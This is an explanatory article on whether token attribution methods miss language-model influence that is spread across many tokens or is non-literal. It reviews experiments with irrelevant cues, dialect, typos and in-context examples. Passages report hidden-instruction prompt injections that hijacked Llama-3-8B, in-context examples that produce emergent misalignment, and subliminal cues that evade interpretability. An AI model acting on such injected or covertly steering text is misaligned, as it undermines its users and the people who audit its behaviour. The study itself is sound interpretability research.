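# Do token attribution methods fail when influence is distributed and non-literal?

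## What is token attribution, and what makes influence distributed or non-literal?

Token attribution methods explain the output of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They score each piece of the prompt by how much it contributed to the output. Developers use the scores to trace a wrong answer to its cause, check whether a source document supports a summary, or attach citations to generated statements. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) states the definition of influence behind most of these methods: tokens influence an output if removing them would substantially change what the model generates.

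That notion fits a prompt in which a few words largely determine the answer. It is less obvious how it applies when an answer shifts because of many words that each matter little alone, or because of words irrelevant to the question.

### Tokens, log-odds and the value function

A language model receives text as tokens, which are fragments from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenisers (the programs that split the text), includes typos such as "doctro" for "doctor" and finds that changing one character can break a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. A typo can therefore change both the number of tokens and which tokens the model receives, so a method that scores tokens may have a different set to score.

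From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Suppose a prompt asks for the digit 5 or 7. The usual measure of the model's leaning is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities:

log-odds = ln( P(5) / P(7) )

A log-odds of zero means that both answers are equally likely, and 2.2 means odds of about nine to one for 5. Log-odds have no limit in either direction, but probabilities are compressed near 0 and 1, which matters when many small effects add up. If ten words each add 0.5 to the log-odds of an answer that starts at even chances, the first raises its probability from 50% to about 62%, and the tenth raises it from 98.9% to 99.3%. The tenth word adds as much to the log-odds as the first, but it seems to do almost nothing when measured by probability, only because nine others came before it.

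To say what a set of tokens contributes, one has to know what the model would do without the others. Write N for the set of all n tokens under study and S for any subset of them. The value function v(S) is the model's output score when only the tokens in S stay and the rest are gone or replaced. Then v(N) is the score for the full prompt and v(∅) the score with none of the studied tokens. Ten tokens have 1,024 subsets and twenty have more than a million, so for all but the shortest prompts nobody computes v in full. (Some papers let S stand for the tokens taken out, which reverses the notation.)

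*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics, calls the value function "often the most consequential modelling choice" in methods based on Shapley values. The choice is difficult because a language model has no setting for a missing token. A method must either delete the token and close up the text, or substitute a mask marker, a neutral word or a paraphrase. The substitute is called the replacement, or the baseline in papers on gradient methods. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the film-review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Deleting "never" turns the review into a fluent complaint. Replacing it with a mask gives the model a different input, with a visible gap, which may get a different score.

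*Model Hypnosis* (Boix-Adsera and Tessler, 2026) avoids leaving a gap in the prompt. It uses prompts with slots that are always filled, for instance with one of 200 animals. The effect of "hornet" is then relative to the other animals that could fill the slot, so there is no need to ask what the model would do with no animal.

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) sorts 26 explanation methods by three choices: how to remove a feature, which model behaviour to explain, and how to summarise each feature's influence. The first two choices determine v. The main families of token attribution differ mostly in how they compute a score from v or from the model behind it.

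Ablation methods remove or replace tokens and record how v changes. The simplest, leave-one-out, removes each token on its own and scores it by the resulting change in v. Lloyd Shapley introduced Shapley values to game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. Applied to a prompt, the method adds the tokens one by one in every possible order and scores each token by the average change in v when it is added.

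Gradient methods measure how fast the model's output changes as a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, changes slightly. Integrated Gradients, the best known of them, adds up these rates of change along a straight line from the baseline to the real input. Interaction methods score groups of tokens as well as single ones. A group's interaction is the part of its joint effect that its tokens' separate effects do not explain. In "never fails", for example, two negative words together make praise.

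### Literal and non-literal influence

A passage often influences a model's answer because it contains the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues show a model a report on an American football game and ask how long kicker Neil Rackers' shortest field goal was. The report mentions field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards, and the model answers 21 yards. Influence is literal when the text gives evidence on the question, as it does here, or tells the model what to answer.

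Text has non-literal influence when it changes a model's answer without stating that answer or giving a reason for it. Boix-Adsera and Tessler put a list of ten animals before a question about whether the model prefers the number 5 or 7. In another of their experiments, a story about a walk in the woods precedes a moral question, and only the paraphrase of each sentence or the placement of typos varies. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) added spaces, typos or a hesitant tone to patients' messages without changing the clinical facts. The models' answers changed in both studies.

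Whether a cue is literal depends on the question being asked. Bavarian dialect in a letter is evidence of where the writer grew up, but not of which job would suit her. A patient's gender is clinically irrelevant only for some conditions, so before swapping genders, Gourabathina and colleagues removed cases such as ovarian and prostate cancer, which cut one of their datasets from 100 cases to 61. The hesitant tone is harder to classify. The study treats it as clinically irrelevant, but a doctor might reasonably find it informative.

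Non-literal influence can still be meaningful. One of Boix-Adsera and Tessler's experiments asked the model Qwen2.5-32B whether it is right to cause one harm to prevent five greater ones. The list that pushed it to "yes" included wasps, rats, vipers and hornets, and the list that pushed it to "no" included penguins, guinea pigs and red pandas. A list of animals is no evidence about the ethics of harm, but the association is easy to guess. The researchers suggest that such cues may correlate weakly with one of the answers, which would help explain why they often work on several models.

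### Distributed and localised influence

Influence is distributed when many tokens together shift the output but each has little or no measurable effect alone. One can test a token alone by adding it to a prompt that lacks the others or by removing it from a prompt that has them all. If any one of ten words is enough to shift the answer, removing a single word changes nothing, and if the shift needs all ten, adding a single word changes nothing. Both patterns count as distributed, although testing tokens one at a time gives opposite results for them.

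Influence that sits in one token or a short phrase is localised. This distinction cuts across the one between literal and non-literal, and all four combinations occur:

- Localised and literal: the "21" in the football report.
- Distributed and literal: a question from HotpotQA, one of the datasets Kang and colleagues use, where the model has to combine sentences from several Wikipedia articles and no single sentence settles the matter.
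- Localised and non-literal: the name on a job application. Audits that change only the name have produced conflicting results, which *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews.
- Distributed and non-literal: the ten animals, or a story in which every sentence has a slightly different wording.

*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann et al., 2025) keeps a non-literal cue roughly constant and varies only how far it spreads through the prompt. The researchers described two writers to a model and asked it, among other things, to match them with occupations. In one version, a label said that a writer "writes in Alemannic German dialect". The other version replaced the label with a passage in the dialect, shown next to its standard German counterpart. The label confines the cue to a few tokens, while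 the passage spreads it through the spelling, vocabulary and grammar of nearly everything the writer wrote. The models showed bias in both versions, more often stronger with the label. An attribution method that highlights the label would look successful in the first version, but it is unclear what it should highlight in the second.

### Six test cases

Real prompts mix these patterns, so idealised cases make it easier to see what a method does. Each case here has ten tokens, and |S| is the number of them that stay in the prompt. The output score v is 0 when there is no shift and 1 when the shift is complete.

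- Additive: v(S) = |S|/10. The prompt is the animal list before "Do you prefer the number 5 or the number 7?", and each animal nudges the model a little further towards 5.
- Threshold with k = 1: v(S) = 1 if |S| ≥ 1, otherwise 0. A job application contains ten dialect words, and any one of them is enough for the model to recommend manual work.
- Threshold with k = 6: v(S) = 1 if |S| ≥ 6, otherwise 0. A ten-sentence story has one ornate word in each sentence, and the model's answer to a moral question changes once most of the sentences sound ornate.
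- Threshold with k = 10: v(S) = 1 only if all ten tokens are there. The first letters of a ten-line poem spell LIGHTHOUSE. Asked whether it would rather live by the sea or in the mountains, the model picks the sea only when the word is complete.
- Parity: v(S) = 1 if |S| is odd, otherwise 0. Ten quotation marks are scattered through a note that precedes a question. An odd number of them leaves a quotation open, so that the question reads as part of somebody's speech.
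- Misspelling rate: v(S) is the share of misspelled words among the words that stay, and 0 if none stay. A patient writes "I hvae a drry cough snice Monday. Shuold I worry?", and the model leans further towards advising home care the higher the rate.

Only the animal list comes from a published experiment, and its ten equal steps are a simplification. Boix-Adsera and Tessler approximate the log-odds by a constant plus one term per slot, β + β₁(s₁) + … + β₁₀(s₁₀), where each term depends on which animal is in that slot. The other prompts are invented examples to make the formulas concrete, and nobody has shown that a LIGHTHOUSE acrostic affects a model's output.

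In the first five cases the tokens are interchangeable, since only their number matters. Parity fits the definition of distributed influence badly, because adding a quotation mark always changes the output completely. It raises v if the number already there is even and lowers v if that number is odd, so a quotation mark's effect has no fixed direction. With all ten in place the count is even, so v(N) = 0, the same as with none. Stacked negations would be the literal counterpart.

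The misspelling rate is different again because it is a whole-text property, a feature of the text that no single token has. If we count each word of the cough message as one unit, even if the tokeniser splits "hvae" into several, four of the ten words are misspelled, so v(N) = 0.4. Deleting the correctly spelled "cough" raises the rate even though the errors are unchanged. Correcting or deleting "hvae" lowers the rate, but deleting it also shortens the message. The choice of replacement therefore determines whether length, another whole-text property, also changes.

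Input length alone can affect a model's answer. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 25,000 spaces between a simple sum and its question lead the model to a wrong answer. It makes little sense to attribute that error to particular spaces. Misspelling has been easier to measure as a quantity. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tests models on text with different amounts of typographical error.

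### What it means to find an influence

A method can "find" an influence in at least three senses. The weakest is detecting that the influence exists, which for the animal list only requires swapping the whole list for another and seeing the answer change. Locating the influence means identifying the tokens responsible, which in the poem are those containing the ten first letters and no others. Describing it means saying how the tokens combine, for instance whether each animal adds a tenth of the effect, or whether ornate words have no effect until the sixth.

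A method can succeed in one of these senses and fail in another. The additive case and the three threshold cases all go from v(∅) = 0 to v(N) = 1 over ten interchangeable tokens. A method that detects this shift and correctly identifies all ten tokens succeeds in the first two senses, but it still cannot tell the four cases apart. This matters in practice because the threshold cases take different numbers of changes to neutralise. Breaking one letter is enough for the LIGHTHOUSE poem, the ornate story needs five ornate words replaced with plain ones, and the job application is safe only when all ten dialect words are gone.

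The influence of parity is hard even to notice, because comparing the full prompt with an empty one shows no difference. The influence of the misspelling rate is easy to notice and to describe briefly ("more errors, more home care"), but there is no agreed answer about where to locate it. One could name the four misspelled words, or all ten words, since the correctly spelled ones also help set the rate.

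### What a score is a score of

Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that an attribution score has no fixed meaning unless the analyst states what question it answers. "Explain the output" is clear enough for a classifier such as a spam filter, which produces a single output. It is less clear for a language model, which writes its answer token by token and uses every token it writes as input for the next. Nguyen proposes that each set of scores come with a contract of five entries, abbreviated SCOPE: the score being explained, the conditioning (what the analyst holds fixed), the output, the process that generates it, and the eligible features, meaning those that can receive credit.

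His example is a request to translate "The dog is black" into French, which the model answers with "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token is eligible, most of the credit for "noir" goes to the model's own words "Le chien est", because they make it easier to predict what comes next. If the analyst holds those words fixed and assigns credit only to the prompt, most of it goes to "black". The model, the prompt and the attribution method are the same in both cases.

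Nguyen measured the effect with Integrated Gradients on OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, over 120 factual questions. When all tokens could receive attribution, the model's own generated tokens received 29%, the user's question 25%, the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the question) 10%, and the chat's formatting markers 36%. Reading these figures as an account of the prompt would suggest that the question mattered less than the model's own words, a mistake Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. Excluding the generated tokens from attribution also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. The rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.63, where 1 would mean an identical order, and nearly half of the top five tokens changed.

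The choice of score mattered about as much. Nguyen attributed the same output token by its logit (the raw number the model computes before converting to probabilities), its probability, and the logarithm of that probability. The rank correlations between the resulting orderings ranged from 0.47 to 0.62. All these results come from one attribution method, one model and answers of at most 16 tokens, so the percentages will not carry over to other settings. The argument depends only on the fact that the order of the tokens can change while the model and the prompt stay the same.

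For the animal list, a contract might specify that the score is the log-odds of 5 against 7, that the output is the first token of the answer, that the model answers at once without reasoning, that the question stays fixed, and that the ten animals are eligible. Each entry affects the scores. If the words of the question become eligible, the tokens "5" and "7" in it can take credit away from the animals. If the model reasons before it answers, the list may affect the answer by changing the reasoning, and scores computed with the reasoning held fixed will miss that effect. If the score is a probability instead of log-odds, ten equal effects become unequal. What replaces a deleted animal has no separate entry among Nguyen's five, but Sarpong and Commey include the reference point in their list of things to report, and the replacement clearly belongs there.

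The choice of which features can receive credit also limits the answers a method can give. In the cough message, the model responds to the rate of misspelling. If only single tokens can receive credit, even a good method can't assign any to that rate and will instead divide it in some proportion among "hvae", "cough" and the other eight words.

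## Are language models really moved by many tokens that look irrelevant?

The animal list is one of four kinds of irrelevant text that Boix-Adsera and Tessler put in front of a question. Another is the walk in the woods, a twenty-sentence story with ten possible paraphrases of each sentence. The third keeps the story's wording but has six forms of each sentence: one clean, three with a misspelled word, one without its capital letter and one without its full stop. The fourth is a block of request metadata in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. It has twelve fields, such as region and priority, each with six possible values.

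One of three questions follows each text: whether the model prefers 5 or 7, whether it is right to cause one harm to prevent five greater ones, or whether the model is conscious. The researchers ran all twelve combinations of the four texts and three questions on 16 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

### Small effects that add up

For each model and setting, they filled the slots at random 12,000 times and recorded the log-odds of the two answers. They then fitted the additive formula, which gives every option in every slot its own fixed effect, and tested it on prompts left out of the fit. In the median case, the formula accounted for about three quarters of the variation between random prompts (an R² of about 0.75), but R² ranged from about 0.3 to 0.99. The fit was worse on average for typos and better for JSON.

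In a random prompt, most of these effects cancel. Suppose each of ten slots pushes the log-odds up or down by 1 with equal chance. The total has a standard deviation of about 3.2, but ten pushes in the same direction add up to 10. On average, the gap between the most extreme prompts the researchers found in each direction was about ten times the standard deviation among random prompts. An ordinary prompt will usually contain cues that push in both directions, because nobody designed it to line the effects up.

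When the tokens' effects push in the same direction, the answer can change completely. Qwen2.5-14B answered 7 with a probability of 99.3% when given one list of animals, and 5 with the same probability when given another. In a six-sentence version of the story, the probability that Qwen3-8B approved of causing one harm to prevent five was 6% with the original wording, 99.93% with one set of paraphrases and 0.000024% with another. Some models initially favoured one answer so strongly that large changes in their log-odds didn't change which answer they preferred.

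A single powerful word could in principle be behind such a reversal. To check, Boix-Adsera and Tessler took the two extreme prompts and computed how much each slot contributed to the gap between them. Calling these contributions g₁, g₂ and so on, they defined an effective number of slots:

L_eff = (g₁ + g₂ + …)² / (g₁² + g₂² + …)

The value is 10 when ten slots contribute equally and 1 when a single slot accounts for the whole effect. For the animal list and the moral question on Qwen2.5-32B, it was 9.3 out of 10. One paraphrase example reached 17.6 out of 20, and one typo example reached 16.9 out of 20.

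JSON was the exception. In an example with the question about 5 and 7, the effective number was only 4.0 out of 12, because the priority field accounted for much of the gap. The prompt that pushed the model to 5 contained the entry "priority: 5". That influence is largely localised, and the model may just be repeating a digit it has read.

The researchers call the individual cues weak. They are weak relative to the total, but they can still be large enough to measure. The move from 6% to 99.93% is about 10 units of log-odds. If the six sentences share it equally, each contributes about 1.7, enough on its own to raise 6% to about 25%. With twenty sentences or typos the shares can be smaller, but nothing in these experiments suggests that they are negligible.

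### How close to additive?

An R² of 0.75 leaves room for interactions, so Boix-Adsera and Tessler measured them directly in an appendix. They allowed only two animals per slot, which gives 1,024 possible lists of ten, and put every one of them to the model. Let xᵢ be +1 or −1 depending on which of the two animals is in slot i. One can then write the log-odds exactly as a sum over all groups T of slots:

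f(x) = sum over T of c(T) × (product of xᵢ for i in T)

The coefficient c(T) measures the joint effect of the slots in T, beyond the effects of smaller groups. The variance of f over all the lists is the sum of the squared coefficients for all nonempty groups, so it splits into a part from single slots, a part from pairs, a part from triples and so on.

The same sum works for the test cases if +1 means a token is kept and −1 means it is removed. The table shows the shares calculated from the test cases' formulas. Its last row shows the shares measured for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over 16 draws of animals.

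| Pattern over ten tokens | Variance from single tokens | Single tokens and pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 100% | 100% |
| Threshold, k = 1 | 1% | 5% |
| Threshold, k = 6 | 64% | 68% |
| Threshold, k = 10 | 1% | 5% |
| Parity | 0% | 0% |
| Measured animal lists | 87.3% | 96.8% |

The animal list is clearly the closest to additive, with a modest correction for pairs of animals. On Llama-3.1-8B, single animals and pairs together accounted for 95.2%. The share also fell as groups got larger in lists of 12 and 14 animals and in a ten-sentence story with one paraphrase per sentence. The appendix doesn't cover typos, whose lower R² makes additivity less certain.

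In another appendix, the researchers reworded the sentence around the list in fifteen ways. Each new wording moved the log-odds of all lists by roughly the same amount and left the effects of the animals almost unchanged. The formula, which was fitted on lists without repeats, was generally less accurate for lists that repeated an animal.

The effects are additive on the log-odds scale, but this is easy to miss on other scales. If an experiment records only which answer the model prefers, the first few animals will seem to have no effect, and then the answer will suddenly switch, as in a threshold case. Most other experiments on irrelevant text record answers or rates of answers, which makes them harder to classify.

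### Models that reason before answering

Boix-Adsera and Tessler tested whether models that think before they answer might discard a list of animals as irrelevant, using two open models and several from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. These models write a chain of thought first, so they couldn't read the log-odds of the final answer in one step. Instead, they collected between 2,500 and 20,000 single answers per setting, fitted the additive formula to those, and estimated the final probabilities from 100 fresh answers per prompt.

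Claude Sonnet 5's probability of answering that it was conscious went from 0% to 100% when only the animals changed. Gemini 3 Flash, set to a high level of reasoning, went from a 1% to a 99% probability of answering with the number 5. Typos raised GPT-5.6-terra's approval in the moral question from 31% to 87%. For the commercial models, the researchers had picked settings in which the answer was not already fixed, so these results show that reasoning does not prevent the effect but give little indication of how often it occurs.

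Prompts with animal cues that worked on one non-reasoning model usually pushed the others in the same direction. Prompts with paraphrases or JSON values sometimes did too, but for typos the transfer was not significant. This may be because each model's tokeniser splits misspelled words differently, although the researchers did not test this explanation.

### Why this might be a hurdle for interpretability

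Boix-Adsera and Tessler call the phenomenon "a major hurdle for AI interpretability" because no cue needs to be influential or suspicious by itself, so methods that look for a few salient tokens or features may miss the effect. They didn't run any attribution methods, so this is a prediction. They also don't explain how a model adds up the cues internally.

For the animal list, the predicted failure may lie more in how people read the scores than in the scores themselves. A method that gave each of the ten animals a tenth of the effect would be right, but a user looking for one highlighted word would see ten faint marks and might conclude that the list had no effect. With paraphrases, it is harder even to say what the right scores are, because the effect of a sentence such as "She trod slowly along the winding pathway" may not belong to any single word.

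### Dialect, reading level and earlier conversation

Outside such constructed prompts, most of the evidence concerns how people write. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal et al., 2026) tested Llama-3.1 8B, OLMo-2 7B and GPT-5.2 on 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice. The user's race was signalled by a name, an explicit label, an earlier conversation, or a translation of the request into African American Vernacular English. For Black users, names and labels shifted the answers in fairly similar ways from question to question (a correlation of about 0.84), but the shifts from dialect matched those from the other signals much less closely (about 0.49).

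To see what else the signals carried, they computed the reading level of each prompt with the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which combines sentence length and word complexity. Reading level predicted the response in all nine combinations of model and task, while the race that the model inferred did so in seven. The effect of reading level differed in size and direction between models. For legal questions, each additional school grade of difficulty lowered the probability of a "yes" by 2.3 percentage points on Llama-3.1 and 0.2 on GPT-5.2, but raised it by 3.7 on OLMo-2.

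OLMo-2 provides the best evidence that wording can affect a model's answers without the model making any guess about the writer. When asked, it never identified the writers of dialect prompts as Black, yet its answers to dialect and standard English differed more than the other two models' answers did.

Reading level is a property of the whole text, so this result most resembles the misspelling-rate case. But Tonneau and colleagues did not vary reading level by itself. An earlier conversation raises it, the dialect lowers it, and the type of signal explains 45% of its variance. The regression compares versions of the same question, so differences between questions can't explain the result, but reading level may still stand in for something that changes with it, such as vocabulary or topic.

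*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) found that the conversation before a question can change a model's answer. The study placed real conversations between people and chatbots before questions whose wording stayed the same. For some groups and subject areas, Llama 3 and Qwen3 gave significantly different answers to more than half of the questions, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The average differences were often small; in recommended salaries, the largest was a little over $400. The study did not analyse which features of the conversations caused the differences. Some users probably stated who they were, which is a localised cue, while others may have revealed it only through style.

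*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) changed much less text. It rewrote only the one-line instruction before the task, using African American Vernacular English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. Across more than 24,000 responses from Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, the dialect versions reduced refusals to nearly zero, while an explicit statement that the user was Black increased them. Dialect also made the responses more negative in tone, especially on politics and religion. Both dialect versions also include a statement that the user needs help, so dialect is not the only difference from the plain instruction.

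The job application test case assumes that any one of ten dialect words is enough. These experiments don't test that assumption, because none of them changes the dialect features one at a time. The labels in the German study by Bui and colleagues show that a few tokens can be enough, but those labels name the dialect explicitly. It is still unknown whether ordinary dialect features add up, make each other redundant, or act through a property of the whole text.

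### Examples that precede an unrelated question

Developers often put a few worked examples in a prompt to show the model what to do. Abram (2026), in *Emergent Inference-Time Semantic Contamination via In-Context Priming*, used examples unrelated to the task. The prompt contained five requests for a number, each with an answer, followed by a request to choose 20 historical or fictional guests for a dinner party. Abram tested nine sets of numbers or strings, including lucky numbers, emergency numbers and codes used by extremists, plus a version without examples. He ran each condition 100 times on three Claude models and counted the criminals, tyrants and other dark figures among the guests.

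Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no shift. Claude Opus 4.6 chose more dark figures after some sets, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's increase was two to four times as large. In a few runs after the extremist codes, Sonnet invited only Nazi leaders. Abram suggests that Haiku, a smaller model, lacks the cultural associations that produce the effect, but three models are too few to establish that.

Part of the shift comes from the repeated question-and-answer format, a property of the whole block of examples, rather than from what the numbers mean. Sonnet's guests became darker after every set of examples, even lucky or arbitrary numbers. When the examples were nonsense strings such as "blarn", it abandoned the dinner party in about 40% of runs and produced more nonsense. One mixed set contained a single extremist code among four other numbers and still led to darker guests, which might mean that one code is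 enough. Abram did not test the numbers singly or vary how many there were, so there is too little evidence to tell whether each number adds to the effect or the effect appears only once there are enough of them.

There is at least some evidence on how much of the prompt matters in emergent misalignment, where a model adopts a narrow bad behaviour and then behaves badly on unrelated matters. Researchers first saw this after training, and Afonin and colleagues reported that examples in a prompt can also produce it. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports, followed by one of 64 questions, most of them on other subjects. One version presented the advice as worked examples, each a user's question with its reckless answer, and ended with the new question and a space for the answer. The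 other presented the same answers as excerpts from documents.

With ten different sets of financial advice, 30.6% of responses were misaligned in the first version and 0.6% in the second. With sports advice, 32.3% and 0.8% were. The gap hardly changed when Liu and colleagues kept only the 35 questions furthest from money, danger, health and crime. It was smaller on Grok 4.1, at about 11 percentage points for financial advice, and a short screening test found no gap on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5.

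The researchers also varied the number of examples on Gemini. With two examples of bad financial advice, 40.6% of the responses coherent enough to score were misaligned, and with four or eight the rate was 39.7%. One would expect this if the examples were redundant, and removing one of the eight should then change little. The nearest test case is the threshold with k = 1, although nobody tried a single example. The rate fell with 16 or more examples, to 7.8% at 64, and none of the test cases predicts that fall. When the examples were false statements instead of bad advice, the rate was 3.3% with two and 16.1% with four, so more than two false statements may be necessary. All these figures come from one set of examples per subject.

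Liu and colleagues paired harmful or safe documents with either a neutral introduction or a request to continue in the same style. When harmful financial documents came with that request, 54.3% of the answers to the 35 unrelated questions were misaligned. The other three combinations produced no misaligned answers. The content and the request work only together, like the letters of the LIGHTHOUSE poem, so a prompt can contain redundant examples and still need both of these components.

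It is debatable whether this influence is non-literal. Reckless financial advice is not evidence about how to cope with loneliness after moving abroad. But a request to continue in the same style is an instruction, and a series of worked examples that ends with a blank for the next answer is close to one. When the same advice appeared as the assistant's earlier turns in a conversation, with no request to continue, at most 4.8% of responses were misaligned.

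### One unrelated number

Some irrelevant text needs no accumulation at all. Zur, Loftus and colleagues, in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, told Qwen-2.5 7B in its system prompt that it loved the number 23 and then asked for its favourite animal. The probability of "cat" rose from 1% to 90%. They call this subliminal prompting, and it worked for 12 of the 18 animals they tried. Their explanation starts from the fact that a model has many more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions in its internal representation, so tokens have to share directions. Raising the probability of one can then raise that of an unrelated one, a link that Zur and colleagues call entanglement. (Subliminal learning, by contrast, happens in training: a model acquires a trait from apparently unrelated data generated by another model that has it.)

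The influence of "23" is non-literal but localised, and it matches none of the six test cases. A method that scores single tokens has a fair chance of finding it, since removing or changing one number should remove the effect. The effect also depends on the model. *It's Owl in the Numbers* reports its largest effect for cats, but *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) reports no link between numbers and cats in Llama-3.2-1B. It does report links for owls, eagles and bears in the instruction-tuned version of that model.

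The jump to 90% is also far from typical. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (Velmurugan, 2026) tested 18 animals with all 1,110 number tokens in Llama-3.1's vocabulary. It checked whether the numbers that become more likely when the model is told it loves an animal also make that animal more likely when the model is told it loves the number. The average correlation was 0.11 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.08 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

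If the link extended to numbers made of several tokens, it would be a small example of distributed non-literal influence. Velmurugan could test this with the Qwen3 models because their tokeniser splits "087" into separate digits. He scored each number by the probability of its whole digit sequence. The positive association did not reappear among three-digit numbers, where the correlation was about −0.05 on both models he tried.

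The correlation seemed to reappear when Velmurugan pooled numbers of one, two and three digits and averaged each score over the digits, which gave +0.10 on the smaller model and +0.23 on the larger. But numbers of different lengths have different typical scores in both directions of the test, which can produce a correlation across the pooled set even if there is none among numbers of the same length. When he standardised the scores within each length, the correlations fell to −0.05 and −0.03, so the apparent joint effect of several digits came from the length of the number.

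## Does removing tokens reveal joint influence?

Leave-one-out takes out each token in turn and records the change in output:

score(i) = v(N) − v(N without i)

For n tokens this takes n + 1 runs of the model, one with the full prompt and one for each removal.

On the animal list, each of the ten animals adds a tenth of the shift, so each scores 0.1 and the scores add up to 1. In the job application, any one of the ten dialect words is enough to produce the shift, so removing one changes nothing and every word scores 0. The ornate story needs six ornate words and has ten, so its words also score 0. In the LIGHTHOUSE poem, removing any letter eliminates the effect, so each letter scores 1 and the scores add up to 10, ten times the shift they should add up to. Removing one of the ten quotation marks leaves an odd number, so v rises from 0 to 1 and each mark scores −1.

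All of these scores correctly measure whether the output depends on one token while the others stay, but that is all they measure. A zero can mean either that the token is irrelevant or that the remaining tokens are enough without it. The job application gets the same ten zeros as a list of ten words that have no effect on the output, even together.

### Removing several tokens at once

Removing five ornate words from the story lowers v from 1 to 0, but removing only four leaves v at 1. Group ablation, which removes several tokens together, can therefore reveal an influence that leave-one-out misses, but only if the group is large enough and contains the right tokens.

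There are 252 ways to choose five tokens from ten. In the ornate story, removing any of these groups eliminates the effect because the words are interchangeable. But if only five of the ten tokens matter, and any one of those five is enough to produce the effect, then exactly one of the 252 groups eliminates it. A prompt of 200 tokens has about 2.5 billion groups of five, and nobody knows beforehand that five is the right size.

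One way to detect joint influence is to guess which tokens act together and remove them all at once, such as every dialect word. This works only if someone already suspects that dialect matters. The alternative is to remove randomly sampled groups of tokens.

### Random removals and a linear fit

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) removes parts of the context at random. It divides the context into sources, usually sentences, and builds a few dozen to a few hundred shortened versions, keeping each source with a probability of one half. For each version, it records the probability that the model produces its original response and converts it to log-odds. It then fits a linear formula for the log-odds in which each source kept adds its own fixed amount, and that amount is the source's score.

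Leaving aside a penalty that ContextCite adds to the fit, and assuming unlimited samples, a token's score is the average output when it stays minus the average output when it goes. With a threshold of k among ten tokens, that equals the chance that exactly k − 1 of the other nine stay. The results for the test cases differ a good deal from those of leave-one-out:

| Pattern over ten tokens | Leave-one-out, per token | Random removals, per token |
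|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Threshold, k = 1 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Threshold, k = 6 | 0 | 0.246 |
| Threshold, k = 10 | 1 | 0.002 |
| Parity | −1 | 0 |

Sampling random halves of the story detects the ornate words because a random half is often close to the threshold. It barely detects the dialect words, since a random half nearly always contains at least one of them. It misses the letters of LIGHTHOUSE, which leave-one-out finds easily, because nearly every sample has already lost some other letter. Shapley values, which average over all orders of adding tokens, give more weight to the very small and very large groups that this sampling rarely produces.

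Random removal gives each token a lower score as the number of redundant tokens grows. If either of two tokens is enough, each scores 0.5. With three tokens, each scores 0.25, and every further token halves the score again. Random removal can therefore detect the influence of a fact stated twice, but can hardly detect that of a cue that runs through a whole page.

### The sparsity penalty

ContextCite fits its formula with LASSO, a form of regression that minimises

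squared error + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

where the w's are the scores and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty favours solutions in which most scores are exactly zero. That saves a lot of computation. In one example, ContextCite uses 32 ablations for a context of 98 sentences, where an ordinary linear fit would have more unknowns than data.

Under ideal conditions, the penalty acts as a threshold. It moves every score towards zero by an amount t, and any score already within t of zero becomes zero. If a prompt has 200 tokens that each add 0.02 to the log-odds of an answer, together they add 4, enough to raise its probability from 12% to 88%. But if t is 0.05, all 200 scores become zero.

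The threshold of 0.05 is only an illustration, because the real one depends on λ and on how the software scales its inputs. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang et al.) adapts the procedure to single tokens and sets λ to 0.01.

The poor fit would also be hard to notice. Each random sample keeps about half of the 200 tokens, which together add about 2 to the log-odds, with a standard deviation of only 0.14. A formula that gives every token a weight of zero and adds a constant of 2 therefore predicts almost every sample well. But it underestimates the log-odds by 2 for the full prompt, the one that needs explaining, and overestimates them by 2 for the empty prompt.

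None of this is inherent in removing tokens. If the effects were exactly additive, an ordinary linear fit to 201 suitable runs would recover every weight. In real models, tokens also interact, and these interactions act as noise in a linear fit, so estimating weak effects takes more data. ContextCite's tests use between 32 and 256 ablations, while Boix-Adsera and Tessler's fit uses 12,000 prompts per setting.

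Scoring larger units also helps. If the 200 tokens form ten sentences of twenty tokens, each sentence adds 0.4 and scores 0.35 after the penalty. The method then finds most of the influence, although it can no longer identify which words within a sentence matter.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues justify the penalty with data on news summaries and on questions about Wikipedia articles. They call a source relevant if removing it changes the probability of the response by a factor of at least two. Few sources qualify, even in long contexts. But this is itself a leave-one-out test with a high threshold, so it would find no relevant token among the 200 above and no relevant word in the job application. The data support sparsity for tasks like these summaries and questions, where a few sentences contain the answer.

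ContextCite does very well when influence is localised. In one experiment, 91 of 100 attempts to take over Llama-3-8B's answers with instructions hidden in documents succeeded. ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction first in 90 of those 91 cases.

### When the context repeats itself

Most of the evidence on redundancy comes from documents that state the same fact more than once. This influence is literal, but removal works the same way when influence is non-literal.

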